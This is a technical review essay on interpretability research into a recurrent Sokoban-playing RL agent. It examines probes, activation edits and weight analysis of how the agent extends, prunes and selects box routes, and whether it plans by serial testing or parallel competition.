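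Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, after merging any that overlapped. Most began in the first five moves, before the agent has had the chance to make the level unsolvable. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) directly measured when computation helps most in a related task, where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets (*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*). They took an agent that runs its recurrent block five times per move and calculated how much expected reward it would lose by using a one-pass agent's choices for the next few moves. The loss peaked in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their targets.

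The agent also has a poor plan when it starts to pace. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to read its plan for the boxes and scored the plan with F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and penalises both wrong and missed predictions. On hard levels the plan scored 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same move number in other episodes where the agent wasn't pacing. During cycles, the score then rose by 0.96 points per step and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 0.60 points and 1.37 squares outside them. The gap was similar on medium levels, where the score rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 outside them.

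Taufeeque and colleagues take the faster improvement as evidence that the agent uses cycles to refine its plan. But they matched steps by move number, not plan quality, and a worse plan has more room to improve. A plan that starts at 51% is 49 points short of perfect, so a gain of 0.96 points closes about 2% of the gap. A gain of 0.60 points closes about the same share of the gap for a plan that starts at 68%. These figures are consistent with plans improving at the same relative rate whether or not the agent was pacing. Pacing may help simply because the plan gets better while the agent does nothing irreversible.

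A low score is also ambiguous, because the score compares the plan with what the agent goes on to do. An agent that was only halfway through laying out its first route would score badly at the start of a cycle, and so would one that had a complete route but rejected it during the cycle.

If the agent paced because its current plan had failed a check, its hidden state might carry some trace of that failure throughout the cycle. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle, and it reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for labelling every step as part of a cycle. They concluded that the agent probably doesn't represent whether it is pacing. The probe wasn't designed to detect whether a plan had passed or failed a check, so the hidden state could still encode that, but there is no sign of a separate pacing mode that a failed check switches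 on.

Some loops look like changes of mind. On a custom-built level with two equally good paths, the agent sets off to the right, turns back after three steps and goes left. A serial tester could do this after rejecting the path on the right, but nothing is wrong with that path, so competition between two closely matched plans is a more natural explanation. On another level, the agent puts a box on a target, removes it to make way for a second box, and then keeps swapping the two. A serial tester with a lasting memory of its failures wouldn't do this. Taufeeque and colleagues say such cases are rare, so they reveal little about how the agent normally decides.

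### Waiting instead of walking

If the agent paces to gain time, standing still for extra thinking steps should work as well as walking. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five moves. In DRC(1,1), extra thinking steps removed about 60% of them. Whenever the agent was about to begin a cycle of N moves, Taufeeque and colleagues then gave it N thinking steps instead and compared its path with the one it had taken after the real cycle. On at least 60% of levels, the two paths were identical for at least 30 moves, which is the median length of a solution to an unfiltered training level.

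This experiment doesn't control for the possibility that the agent would have taken the same path on some levels without extra time. To count those levels, researchers could restore the agent's memory to its state before the cycle and force it to make the first move that followed the cycle. If the paths then matched much less often, the agreement would be due to the extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the agent for 800 million steps with a no-op action that let it wait. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for waiting was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the version. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited. The total number of steps it spent in cycles, including waits, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. Waiting had replaced much of the walking, as one would expect if the agent had been walking in cycles only to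 gain time.

Penalizing no-ops less than moves gives an agent another reason to wait. Hanna and Corrado assume in their theory that no reward is negative, because an agent that faces only penalties can gain by delaying them and will then keep thinking just to do that. A Sokoban agent on a level it expects to lose is in a similar position, since the penalty is 0.05 for waiting and 0.1 for walking. This is less of a concern here because Taufeeque and colleagues excluded cycles after the last box placement, when an agent that has lost the level circles until time runs out. If avoiding penalties were the main motive, the total time spent in cycles should also have grown as the penalty for waiting fell, but it didn't.

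The retrained agents solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels, depending on the version. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this performance as similar, but the ten-point spread is twice the effect of adding six thinking steps. The versions may therefore differ in more than where they use their spare steps.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes pacing as the policy seeking extra computation when it needs it, and the experiments support that description well. The agent paces when its plan is poor, paces less when it is given extra thinking steps, and waits instead if waiting carries a smaller penalty. In terms of the signatures, something in the network affects when it commits to a plan. That could be an evaluation of a complete candidate, the weakness of an incomplete plan, or close competition between two plans. None of these experiments shows the agent dropping a complete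 candidate during a cycle.

### Planning on the move

Counting cycles can't reveal how many attempts an agent makes, because it can also plan while it walks somewhere useful. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, studied how much computation an agent can spread over its moves in this way. They trained Sokoban agents that run through their layers only once per move. Some agents carried their memory from one move to the next, while others started afresh each time. The number of layers ranged from 1 to 16, and the researchers adjusted the width of the layers so that the total computation per move stayed about the same. With the largest computing budget, the agents solved these shares of 1,000 unfiltered test levels:

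| Layers | Memory carried between moves | Memory reset at every move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

An agent without a memory needs many layers because it has to work out each move from scratch, while an agent with a memory does best with two to four. Its performance declines at 8 and 16 layers, which may be because deep recurrent networks are hard to train. Anokhin and colleagues mention this as a possible influence on their results, and also note that the LSTM design may favour agents with a memory. When they repeated the comparison with a simpler kind of layer, the agents with a memory again needed fewer layers.

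Probes showed that the four-layer agent started a level with a more complete plan for its own movements than the two-layer agent. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and the two solved almost the same share of levels. The one-layer agent also narrowed its gap with the eight-layer agent but never quite closed it. Computation on later moves can therefore make up for having fewer layers within a move, and the agent doesn't have to walk in circles to get it. Pacing would be most useful when the agent has no harmless moves left but its plan is still incomplete.

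The substitution works for any calculation that the network can spread over several passes. A shallow agent would catch up after a few moves whether each pass extended a route by a few squares or tested one candidate. Extra computation can also produce large gains without any evidence of search. In Ghugare and colleagues' hardest tasks, going from one recurrent step per move to ten raised performance up to tenfold. To find out why, they trained a five-step agent on experience collected by a one-step agent, and it learned to perform far better than the one-step agent. They concluded that most of the benefit comes from representing more complicated policies, not from collecting better experience.

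One of their tasks was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours and the player has to reach a given pattern. On a 4×5 board, the agent with ten recurrent steps solved 72% of training tasks, while a deep network with about five times as many weights solved 0.3%. Lights Out can be solved without guessing, by working through a system of linear equations in a fixed order. A network could therefore gain a lot from extra steps on this puzzle without proposing any candidate that it later rejected.

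## Probing experiments: how a Sokoban agent's plan forms and is revised

Extra time could help a Sokoban agent by letting it lengthen one plan or reject several. Researchers have to read the plan as it forms to find out which happens. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both did this with linear probes and found similar plans, but they drew different conclusions about how the agent arrives at them.

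### Reading the plan square by square

Besides their probes for box pushes, Bush and colleagues trained probes to read the direction of the agent's approach when it next steps onto each square. Both kinds of probe choose among five labels, the four directions and "never". The labels describe only future moves, so a square's push label changes to "never" once the agent has pushed the last box off it.

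Each 1×1 probe reads one square of a single layer's cell state, the longer-lasting part of the LSTM's memory. The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be right most of the time. The team therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. Such a probe could score at most 20% on this measure.

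In the second layer, the box-push probes scored 93%, while probes given the same square of the raw board scored 25%. For the agent's own steps, the scores were 86% and 23%. This baseline is easy to beat because a single raw square shows little more than whether it holds a wall, a box or a target. When both kinds of box-push probe received a 3×3 patch, the raw-board score rose to 52% and the second-layer score only to 95%. The network evidently works out each box's route from the wider board and stores the result at the squares along it.

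The readings usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. The agent's plan for its own movements contains many more mistakes than its plan for pushing the boxes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent plans the boxes' routes first and fits its own movements around them.

### Routes that appear and vanish

On small handcrafted levels, the team followed the box arrows over the first few ticks or moves. In one level, the arrows after the first tick show a short route for a box at the upper left, down into a corridor and then right to the central target. This route can't work because the box would block the corridor, so the agent couldn't get to its left side to push it right, or reach another box and target at the lower left. Over the following ticks, the arrows in the corridor disappear and a longer route for the same box appears. In another level,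 the arrows show the shortest route after the first tick and start to change at the next. The shortest route required a push to the left that the agent couldn't make.

Sometimes a box's destination changes too. In one level, arrows lead both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target for the first three ticks. The upper-left box can't reach any other target, so the agent would lose the level if it put the lower-left box there. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box gets a new route to a target at the top.

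If a route for one box counts as a candidate, these cases look like serial candidate testing, because one readable route replaces another. Bush and colleagues write that the agent appears to realise that its first route is infeasible, but the arrows show only the replacement. They also give only five examples of each kind, on levels designed to make plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the agent revises a route on ordinary levels.

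One example fits competition better than serial testing. The agent first extends a route from the lower-left box towards a target at the lower right, where it conflicts with another box's route. The agent then connects the lower-left box to a route to the top-left target, which the team says it had already constructed. The two routes seem to have existed side by side, whereas a serial tester would propose the second after rejecting the first.

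A set of corridor levels shows more clearly what makes the agent drop a move. The agent starts next to a box, which is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. A second box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the near box straight onto its target, it seals the corridor and loses the level. Bush and colleagues made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths. The agent solves at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without any thinking steps, but needs three steps to do the same with 14-square corridors.

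During those steps, the probes show a path for the agent growing backwards from the box at the far end. The losing push stays in the plan until this path reaches the entrance, and then the agent plans to push the near box out of the way instead, which it does. The simpler explanation is that the push stays in the plan until a conflicting path reaches it, which requires no separate judgment of the push. A check that followed the corridor square by square would also take longer in a longer corridor, but it would add such a judgment.

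Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a new route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in three examples and kept the longer route in two. The researchers conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching. That would be satisficing, because the agent would be keeping a route that works without looking for a better one.

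The timing gives this idea slight support. The agent switched in both examples where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, and not in the only example where it disappeared after the third. A plan that settles over the first few moves would produce this pattern, but so would competition between routes, if an established route became strong enough to suppress a new one.

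### Does the plan get better?

Probe scores rose over 15 ticks of forced waiting in all three layers of the network. The score measures how well the plan matches the agent's later behaviour. Bush and colleagues treat it as a measure of plan quality, but a plan that matches later behaviour isn't necessarily good. If the agent started with a winning plan, switched to a losing one and followed it, the score would still rise. The evidence that plans tend to improve comes instead from the agent solving more levels after thinking.

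The study of 50 training checkpoints linked more readable plans to larger gains from thinking time. The team trained new probes at each checkpoint because the labels depend on how the agent behaves at that stage. They also measured how much the probe score rose between the first and fifteenth extra tick, and found that checkpoints with a larger rise solved more additional levels. This links the benefit to changes in the plan during thinking, not just to having a readable plan, but it is a correlation between two abilities that appear early in the same training run.

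Two other agents show that the link is weak. One has a single layer that runs nine times per move, and the other has nine layers that each run once. In both, the probe readings match later behaviour better as the agent thinks. Five thinking steps give the single-layer agent 45 extra ticks and the nine-layer agent five, but the single-layer agent solves only 0.8% more of the medium levels, while the nine-layer agent solves 5.3% more. If each tick tested one candidate and the two agents' candidates were equally good, the single-layer agent should have gained more.

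### Rewriting the plan

To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. If g is the cell state at a square and w_k is the probe's list of weights for label k, the edited state is

g′ = g + w_k.

They drew 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections turned these into 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short option. At every step, they added the "never" weights to the squares on the short option, and they added a direction at the start of the long option until the agent took it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained, random probes.

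| Intended change | Probe used for the edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long path | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent takes the long path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box takes the long route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits to the agent's path succeeded about 30% of the time, though the rate varied widely between random probes. Evidently, a strong enough disturbance on the short path can drive the agent off it. The contrast between trained and random edits was clearest in the third layer, where trained edits rerouted the box 80.6% of the time and random edits 4.1%.

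These experiments show that the decoded plan guides behaviour, but not how the agent chooses between plans, because the edit closes one route and opens another by hand.

A further experiment comes closer to finding a check. The team built 200 more corridor levels that the agent does not solve without thinking time. They edited the agent's plan at the corridor entrance so that it included walking in, as it would after enough thinking. In the second layer, this edit often made the agent push the near box aside and solve the level. Editing the near box's planned push directly had no more effect in that layer than a random edit. In the third layer, the box edit worked much better than the edit to the agent's path.

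Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between plans in the second layer or between the second and third, and updates box routes in the third. When they added one path, the network itself removed a push that conflicted with it. But a fixed inhibitory connection could do this if a planned step onto a square always weakened any plan to push a box there, so the experiment doesn't show that the network evaluates a whole candidate plan.

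### Harder levels and weaker effects

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise these handcrafted levels because most don't require long-term planning. They tested their own probes on the hard Boxoban levels. Their box-direction probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 score of 72.3%.

Their intervention was also more demanding. They changed the planned direction at a single square and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. On average, edits to box directions worked 49.3% of the time, and edits to the agent's direction worked 7.1% of the time. Box edits tended to fail when the new push would obviously get a box stuck, so the team also calculated a best-case figure. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing such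 a deadlock, which raised the box figure to 82.5%.

Extra chances alone could account for the increase in the best-case figure. Three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success 87% of the time, because 1 − 0.507³ ≈ 0.87. The figure therefore does not establish that the edits nearly always work unless they would ruin the level. Separate success rates for safe and unsafe pushes would show more clearly how far the agent resists deadlocks.

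Such resistance could come from a check that blocks bad proposals inserted by an experimenter. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest instead that it occurs because they edit only the current square, so the neighbouring squares still hold the old plan and contradict the new direction. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by writing in a complete, consistent route that ends in a deadlock. If the agent still did not follow it, contradictory squares could not be the reason.

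The team also forced the agent to begin needlessly long plans. Once the forcing stopped, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it. An agent that accepted any workable route would have kept the long one. This agent's acceptance rule might take length into account. Alternatively, the shorter route might have survived in the squares that the team didn't edit and become dominant again, which competition between routes would explain without any acceptance rule.

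### Search or no search

Bush and colleagues conclude that their agent performs a parallel, bidirectional search and evaluates plans as it goes. It extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, works on several at once, and revises those that fail or conflict. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that their agent doesn't search for the highest-valued plan. They did see the agent's plan change in one level, where the probe first predicts that a box will go down and right, and later predicts a different route. But they found no sign that the agent holds several plans at once, and no mechanism that compares them.

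Part of the disagreement is over the word "parallel". Bush and colleagues mostly use it to mean that routes for different boxes grow during the same tick. These routes are parts of one plan, so they don't contradict Taufeeque and colleagues' failure to find simultaneous rival plans. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained their network for eight times as long, and a more experienced agent may propose fewer routes that it later drops.

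The team did not find a value for each plan, but their method makes this weak evidence that none exists. They trained a probe to predict the network's estimate of the total reward to come. With the whole board as input, the probe explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that estimate, depending on the layer. With one square at a time, it explained 41.0% to 79.2%. They then checked by eye whether the single-square readings followed the values of different plans, and saw no such pattern.

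Because that estimate covers the whole situation, none of the probe's examples was labelled with the value of a rejected plan, so the probe was unlikely to learn to read one. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the probe mainly counts the squares the agent is going to step on, since every step reduces the reward.

Later work from the same group moved towards describing the agent's planning as search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* supports the bidirectional account with evidence from the network's weights, including weights that prune blocked paths. Bidirectional search does not imply serial testing, however, because a network could build a route from both ends without ever evaluating a finished one.

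Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, partially replicated the earlier study, which Chung had co-authored. They gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, but withheld the study's findings. Over three runs, the research agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. They did best on the probing results and were weaker on interventions and on how plans develop, so their failure to recover the bidirectional search isn't evidence against it. The results do suggest that the square-by-square plan is easier to find than the process that builds it.

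### Why rejected routes are hard to read

Both teams took their probe labels from what the agent eventually did, so a correct reading of a rejected route counts as an error. This can train a probe to miss rejected candidates. Suppose a network marks 100 squares as part of some route under consideration, and a separate signal marks the 60 that belong to accepted routes. The agent later pushes boxes off exactly those 60 squares. A probe trained on this behaviour will learn to use the acceptance signal, which predicts every push correctly, and ignore the other signal, which is wrong on 40 squares. Its readings will show accepted routes appearing fully formed, even if the network is constantly testing candidates.

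The probes picked up some abandoned routes, so the network must encode at least some of them in much the same way as the plans it follows. But a wrong arrow can also come from an unfinished route or a misreading by the probe. In Bush and colleagues' results, 7% to 10% of the pushes predicted from the second layer are wrong, depending on the direction, compared with 10% to 20% from the first layer. One wrong arrow is therefore weak evidence of a candidate. A connected route that leads to a target and then disappears is stronger evidence, because several independent misreadings are unlikely to form such a route.

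The choice of training data adds to the problem. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of every episode because the plan is still forming then. Rejected routes are likely to be most common in those steps, and most pacing begins in them. Bush and colleagues included the early steps, but trained only on the state after each step's third tick. When they read the plan after the first or second tick, they were applying the probe to a kind of state it hadn't been trained on.

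Box arrows also leave out the order in which the agent will move the boxes, as Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge. In many levels, that order decides whether the agent wins. If the agent rejected one order and adopted another with the same routes, the arrows wouldn't change. It is also possible to mistake two directions on one square for competing plans when they aren't. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that when two boxes will cross the same square at different times, the network can hold both pushes in separate parts of its memory.

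Even a clear change from one route to another doesn't show that a check caused it, because refinement or competition could produce the same arrows.

### Designing a probe for verdicts

A better probe would need labels that don't depend on what the agent finally does. An experimenter could get them by adapting a handcrafted level from Bush and colleagues, in which the agent first plans to push a box up through a corridor but can't get underneath the box to do so. A twin of the level would add an opening that lets the agent get underneath. The route the agent first plans should be the same in both versions, but it would work only in the twin. An ordinary search program could then label each route as workable or not.

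The experimenter would need many such pairs, and would train the probe on the ticks during which the tempting route is present. The position of the decisive opening should vary between pairs, and both versions should contain other openings that make no difference. Otherwise the probe could score well by detecting a missing wall. Some levels should also contain one workable and one unworkable route, so that the probe has to distinguish between routes, not just between levels. Running the same probe on the raw board would show how well it can predict the answer without the agent's activations.

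The timing of the signal would then help identify its role. If the probe can first read the signal after the route appears but before the route starts to fade, the signal could be a verdict on the route. If the probe can read it only as the route fades, the probe may just be detecting the fading.

A verdict that comes at the right time still has to affect what happens next, so the experimenter would have to change it without changing the route. Let v be the direction in the hidden state that the verdict probe reads, and let Pv be the part of v that the route probes can also detect. The edit is

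h′ = h + α(v − Pv),

where α sets its size and direction. The remaining part, v − Pv, is at right angles to every route probe's weights, so the arrows stay the same at the moment of the edit. If the agent then drops a workable route and proposes another, the verdict is probably controlling the search. If almost nothing remains of v after subtracting Pv, the supposed verdict may be no more than the strength of the route itself, which is what parallel competition would predict.

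## Weight analysis: how the Sokoban network extends, prunes and selects paths

A network's weights show how each part of its hidden state affects the others, so they can help explain why one readable route replaces another. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Mohammad Taufeeque, Aaron Tucker, Adam Gleave and Adrià Garriga-Alonso partly reverse-engineered the DRC(3,3) agent by studying its weights. They describe a network in which paths grow from both ends, shrink back from obstacles and suppress one another.

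### Path channels

Half of the numbers in the agent's hidden state are the outputs that its layers pass to each other and to the next tick. They form 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid of numbers the size of the board. The team inspected all 96 by hand and found that 59 store paths. For example, if a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square. (Some channels use strong negative values instead, and many are shifted by a square or two.) Researchers can therefore read the plan without training a probe.

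Of these path channels, 20 store pushes, 10 store the agent's own steps and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark objects, mostly targets, and eight hold the agent's next action. The team couldn't find a clear meaning for the remaining 21.

Some path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, while others predict later moves, up to the end of the level. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the first push suppresses the second in the short-term channels, and the second stays in a long-term channel. Once the agent makes the first push, the suppression ends and the second push moves into a short-term channel. Someone watching only the short-term channels would mistake this for a change of plan.

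To test whether path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the team replaced their stored values with values recomputed from the previous board alone. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 non-path channels cut the rate by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the team also did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3%. The network clearly relies on what it stores in the path channels, but the non-path channels also carry useful information.

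The team then edited the channels on 10,000 moves to try to change the agent's move. Edits to the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, and edits to the agent-movement channels worked 53.2%. The second rate is lower partly because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the team didn't exclude pushes. An edit counted as a success if the agent took any of the alternative moves. The earlier probes' best-case figure of 82.5% included the same extra chances of success, so it is comparable to the 86.3%.

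Edits to one group of next-action channels worked 99.7% of the time. This success rate confirms the channels' labels but is little evidence about planning, because these channels feed directly into the block that picks the move.

### Growing a path from both ends

The network updates its channels with kernels, which are small grids of weights used to calculate a square's new value from the old values around it. Because the network applies the same kernels at every square, many paths can grow during the same tick.

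The first kernels respond to the board image. Around a box, they activate a few squares in the direction of a possible push. Around a target, they activate squares on the opposite side, from which a push would bring a box towards the target. Short path fragments therefore start at both boxes and targets.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen the fragments. If "box right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates it at the square to the left, tracing a path back from a target. Turn kernels activate a channel for a different direction. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it.

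On its own, extension would carry a path through targets and walls. The picture of the board and the channels that mark targets prevent this by sending negative signals to those squares. Many impossible steps therefore never enter the plan, so there is no finished candidate to reject, just as there is none when solving an equation by algebra.

The kernels are also messier than this description suggests. The team's clearest pictures are averages over many kernels, and most of the individual kernels they show don't match the ideal pattern, often because the pattern is shifted or covers an extra square or two. The team also found plan extension kernels in four other networks they trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

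A path also gets shorter as the agent follows it. After each move, the kernels that detect the agent's or box's new position in the image delete the completed step from the path. Researchers looking for rejected candidates have to exclude these deletions.

### How a failed path dies back

The extension kernels can carry both positive and negative values. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value there can spread back along the path and erase it, which the team calls backtracking.

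Suppose a box on square 1 can go right or down. The way right crosses squares 2 and 3 and ends at a wall, while the way down leads to a target. The numbers are illustrative, and the rules are much simpler than the network's. The wall has a constant value of −1. In each round, every square on the way right adds the previous value of the square ahead to its own if that value is negative. No value can fall below −1. The push down has constant support of 0.5, minus any positive value for the push right on the same square, and it can't fall below 0.

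| Round | Push right, square 1 | Push right, square 2 | Push right, square 3 | Push down, square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

For three rounds, the plan at square 1 doesn't change, even though the path ahead is already failing. The push down has the same support in every round, but the push right suppresses it until round 4, when the push right has become too weak to do so. The box therefore appears to switch routes abruptly.

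The team observed the process in a 20×20 level, where one path grows forward from the box and another grows backward from the target. Because the second path grows backward, it stores downward pushes as it climbs. It could turn at a fork (D1), but the straight kernels are stronger, so it keeps climbing until it hits a wall at D2. It turns there and hits another wall at D3.

A strong negative value at D3 then spreads back towards D2 and weakens the downward pushes at D1. Those pushes had suppressed the turn at D1, which now becomes active. The path grows in that direction until it meets the path from the box, and the correct route is complete 12 ticks after the snapshot of the dead end.

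The negative value may depend on both the path and the wall. The team shows that a channel's output h at a square is roughly

h = o · tanh(μ + i · j),

where i, j and o are gates that the network recalculates at every tick, and μ is a constant that stands in for the older memory. (This leaves something out, since replacing the previous cell state with its average lowers performance by 21%.) Path extension raises i, while o is strongly negative on wall squares. Taking μ as zero, suppose a path has reached a square and i · j is 0.8. If o is 0.9 because the square is open floor, h is 0.60. If o is −0.9 because the square is a wall, h is −0.60. If no path has reached the square, i · j is near zero and so is h.

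If this simplified picture is right, the negative value appears only after a path reaches an obstacle, as we would expect if it were an evaluation of that path. Researchers could test this by recording the value at the same wall square with and without a path leading to it.

To confirm that the negative values cause the backtracking, the team made the values on the wall squares near D3 positive. The network no longer pruned the failed path, and it planned a route straight through the wall. This intervention is close to changing a verdict from "fail" to "pass", and the result is what we would expect from serial testing.

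However, changing −0.6 to 0.6 also adds a step to the candidate path, because a positive value on a wall square in a path channel represents a push from that square. Setting the value to zero would be a better test because it would only remove the evidence against the path.

The team repeated the edit on moves from 512 levels, choosing cases in which the activation of a planned step fell by more than half in a single move, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had been negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding deadlocks.

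These figures are evidence that the backtracking mechanism operates beyond a single custom level. But a positive neighbour can also sustain a step through the extension kernels, so the figures may overstate how much of the fall the negative value caused. The team also selected cases that already looked like pruning, so the figures don't measure how often the agent prunes a path in normal play.

A network can also use negative values to rule out paths that it never proposed. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short FAR AI post about the work that led to the Sokoban project, describes a network that learned to solve 9×9 mazes and then ran on a 33×33 maze with exactly one path between any two places. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies kernels across a picture.) Pictures of its output over 40 iterations suggest that the network marks all the clear dead ends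 as negative and spreads those values back to the junctions. Once all but one of the paths into a junction are negative, the negative values spread into the remaining path.

The maze network finds the solution by elimination, without having to try a route first. In the Sokoban level, the path reaches D3 before the negative value spreads back from that square. The Sokoban agent therefore comes closer to testing a candidate, even though both networks erase dead ends in much the same way.

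### Choosing between live paths

The agent can have two complete routes for the same box active at once. The team built a level with two equally good routes, one starting with a push down and the other with a push right. At first, both had similar activations. Over the next two steps, the slightly stronger route suppressed the other.

This winner-takes-all effect comes from negative weights between short-term channels for different directions. When "box down" is strongly active at a square, it lowers "box right" at that square, and vice versa. Setting the weights between these two channels to zero left both routes active, which confirms that these weights cause the selection.

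In an earlier probing study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence of simultaneous rival plans. The weight analysis did find such plans, on a level designed to produce them. All but one of the plans faded, as expected if they compete in parallel.

In another test, the team wrote two unfinished routes for a box into the agent's starting memory. The finished routes would be 13 and 7 squares long. When each had two squares left to fill, both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation and suppressed the shorter one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the shorter one won.

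The network therefore seems to select whichever route connects first, regardless of length, and to break ties by activation strength. On normal levels this is usually the shortest route, because paths grow one square at a time and short ones finish sooner. The team could only distinguish selecting the first route to connect from selecting the shortest by giving the long route a head start.

This is a mild case of an acceptance rule that differs from what training rewarded. Six extra pushes lower the score by at least 0.6 points, but the strength of a path doesn't reflect that penalty. The rule also resembles satisficing, since the network takes a route that works without comparing lengths. But unlike a serial satisficer, which would examine the second route only after rejecting the first, the network extends both routes together and may drop one that would have worked.

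### Why long paths fail

The weights also explain the agent's failure on zig-zag levels of 16×16 and larger. On boards much bigger than those used in training, activation fades as a path gets longer. In a 40×40 version of the backtracking level, the plan can't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. During training, the kernels only had to be strong enough for 10×10 boards, where boxes and targets are never far apart.

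Without retraining the agent, the team multiplied two sets of its hidden-state update weights by 1.2. The agent could then solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It had previously failed the backtracking level at 30×30, but could now solve it at 40×40.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small change can matter. If each extension passes on 80% of the activation, only 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%, is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 54% over the same distance. Extra thinking steps don't change the share each extension passes on, which may be why they didn't help the agent on the larger zig-zag levels.

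Stronger weights can interfere with backtracking. When the weights were scaled by a factor of 1.4 on a 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and couldn't backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. (According to the main text, 1.4 helped on a 40×40 level, but the appendix attributes this to 1.2 and uses 1.4 as the example of failure.) In the simplified calculation, a factor of 1.4 makes each extension pass on 112% of the activation, so a path would grow stronger as it spread. Such a path could sustain itself even after hitting a wall, so the weights must be weak enough for bad paths to die out while still being strong enough to extend good ones.

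### How close this comes to serial testing

If a path fragment counts as a candidate, the backtracking example includes much of what serial testing requires. The network proposes a fragment, a negative signal appears where it fails, and another branch replaces it. The team's edits show that this signal affects whether the network keeps the fragment.

The process fits parallel competition, with local checks that can weaken a competitor, better than it fits serial testing. Many fragments grow at the same time, and the branch that takes over at D1 was already available and only needed its rival to weaken. Inhibition determined which branch was active both before and after the failure.

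Those checks are also narrow. The negative signal at D3 registers that a path has run into a wall, but not whether a complete route would leave another box stranded, which is often why a Sokoban plan fails. The team describes no mechanism that accepts or rejects a finished plan as a whole and then starts another.

The signal would be hard to isolate with the verdict probe proposed earlier, because the network stores it as a negative value in the same channels that store the route. Removing everything a route probe can detect might therefore leave almost nothing to edit. An experimenter would have to intervene earlier, for example by blocking the wall's effect on gate o while the path was still growing.

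### From "value function" to "planning-like"

The team's description of the network has become more cautious in places. In a 2024 post, Taufeeque and colleagues called the agent a mesa-optimizer but added that it might not behave as a utility maximizer, a system that always chooses whatever it values most. The June 2025 version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* went further. It argued that the strengths of the paths work like a value function, which estimates how good a plan is, and presented the agent as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

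The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) describes the kernels as part of a learned transition model, a model of how moves change the board, and calls the algorithm "planning-like". It mentions neither a value function nor a mesa-optimizer. But Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' slides for the conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, still list "sort of a value function" and call the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

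The abstract's wording fits the evidence better. A value function should track expected reward, but the network selected the longer route even though it would earn less reward. Path strengths still determine which route the network selects, and negative values spread back from failures, much as bad outcomes lower the value of earlier moves in a conventional search program.

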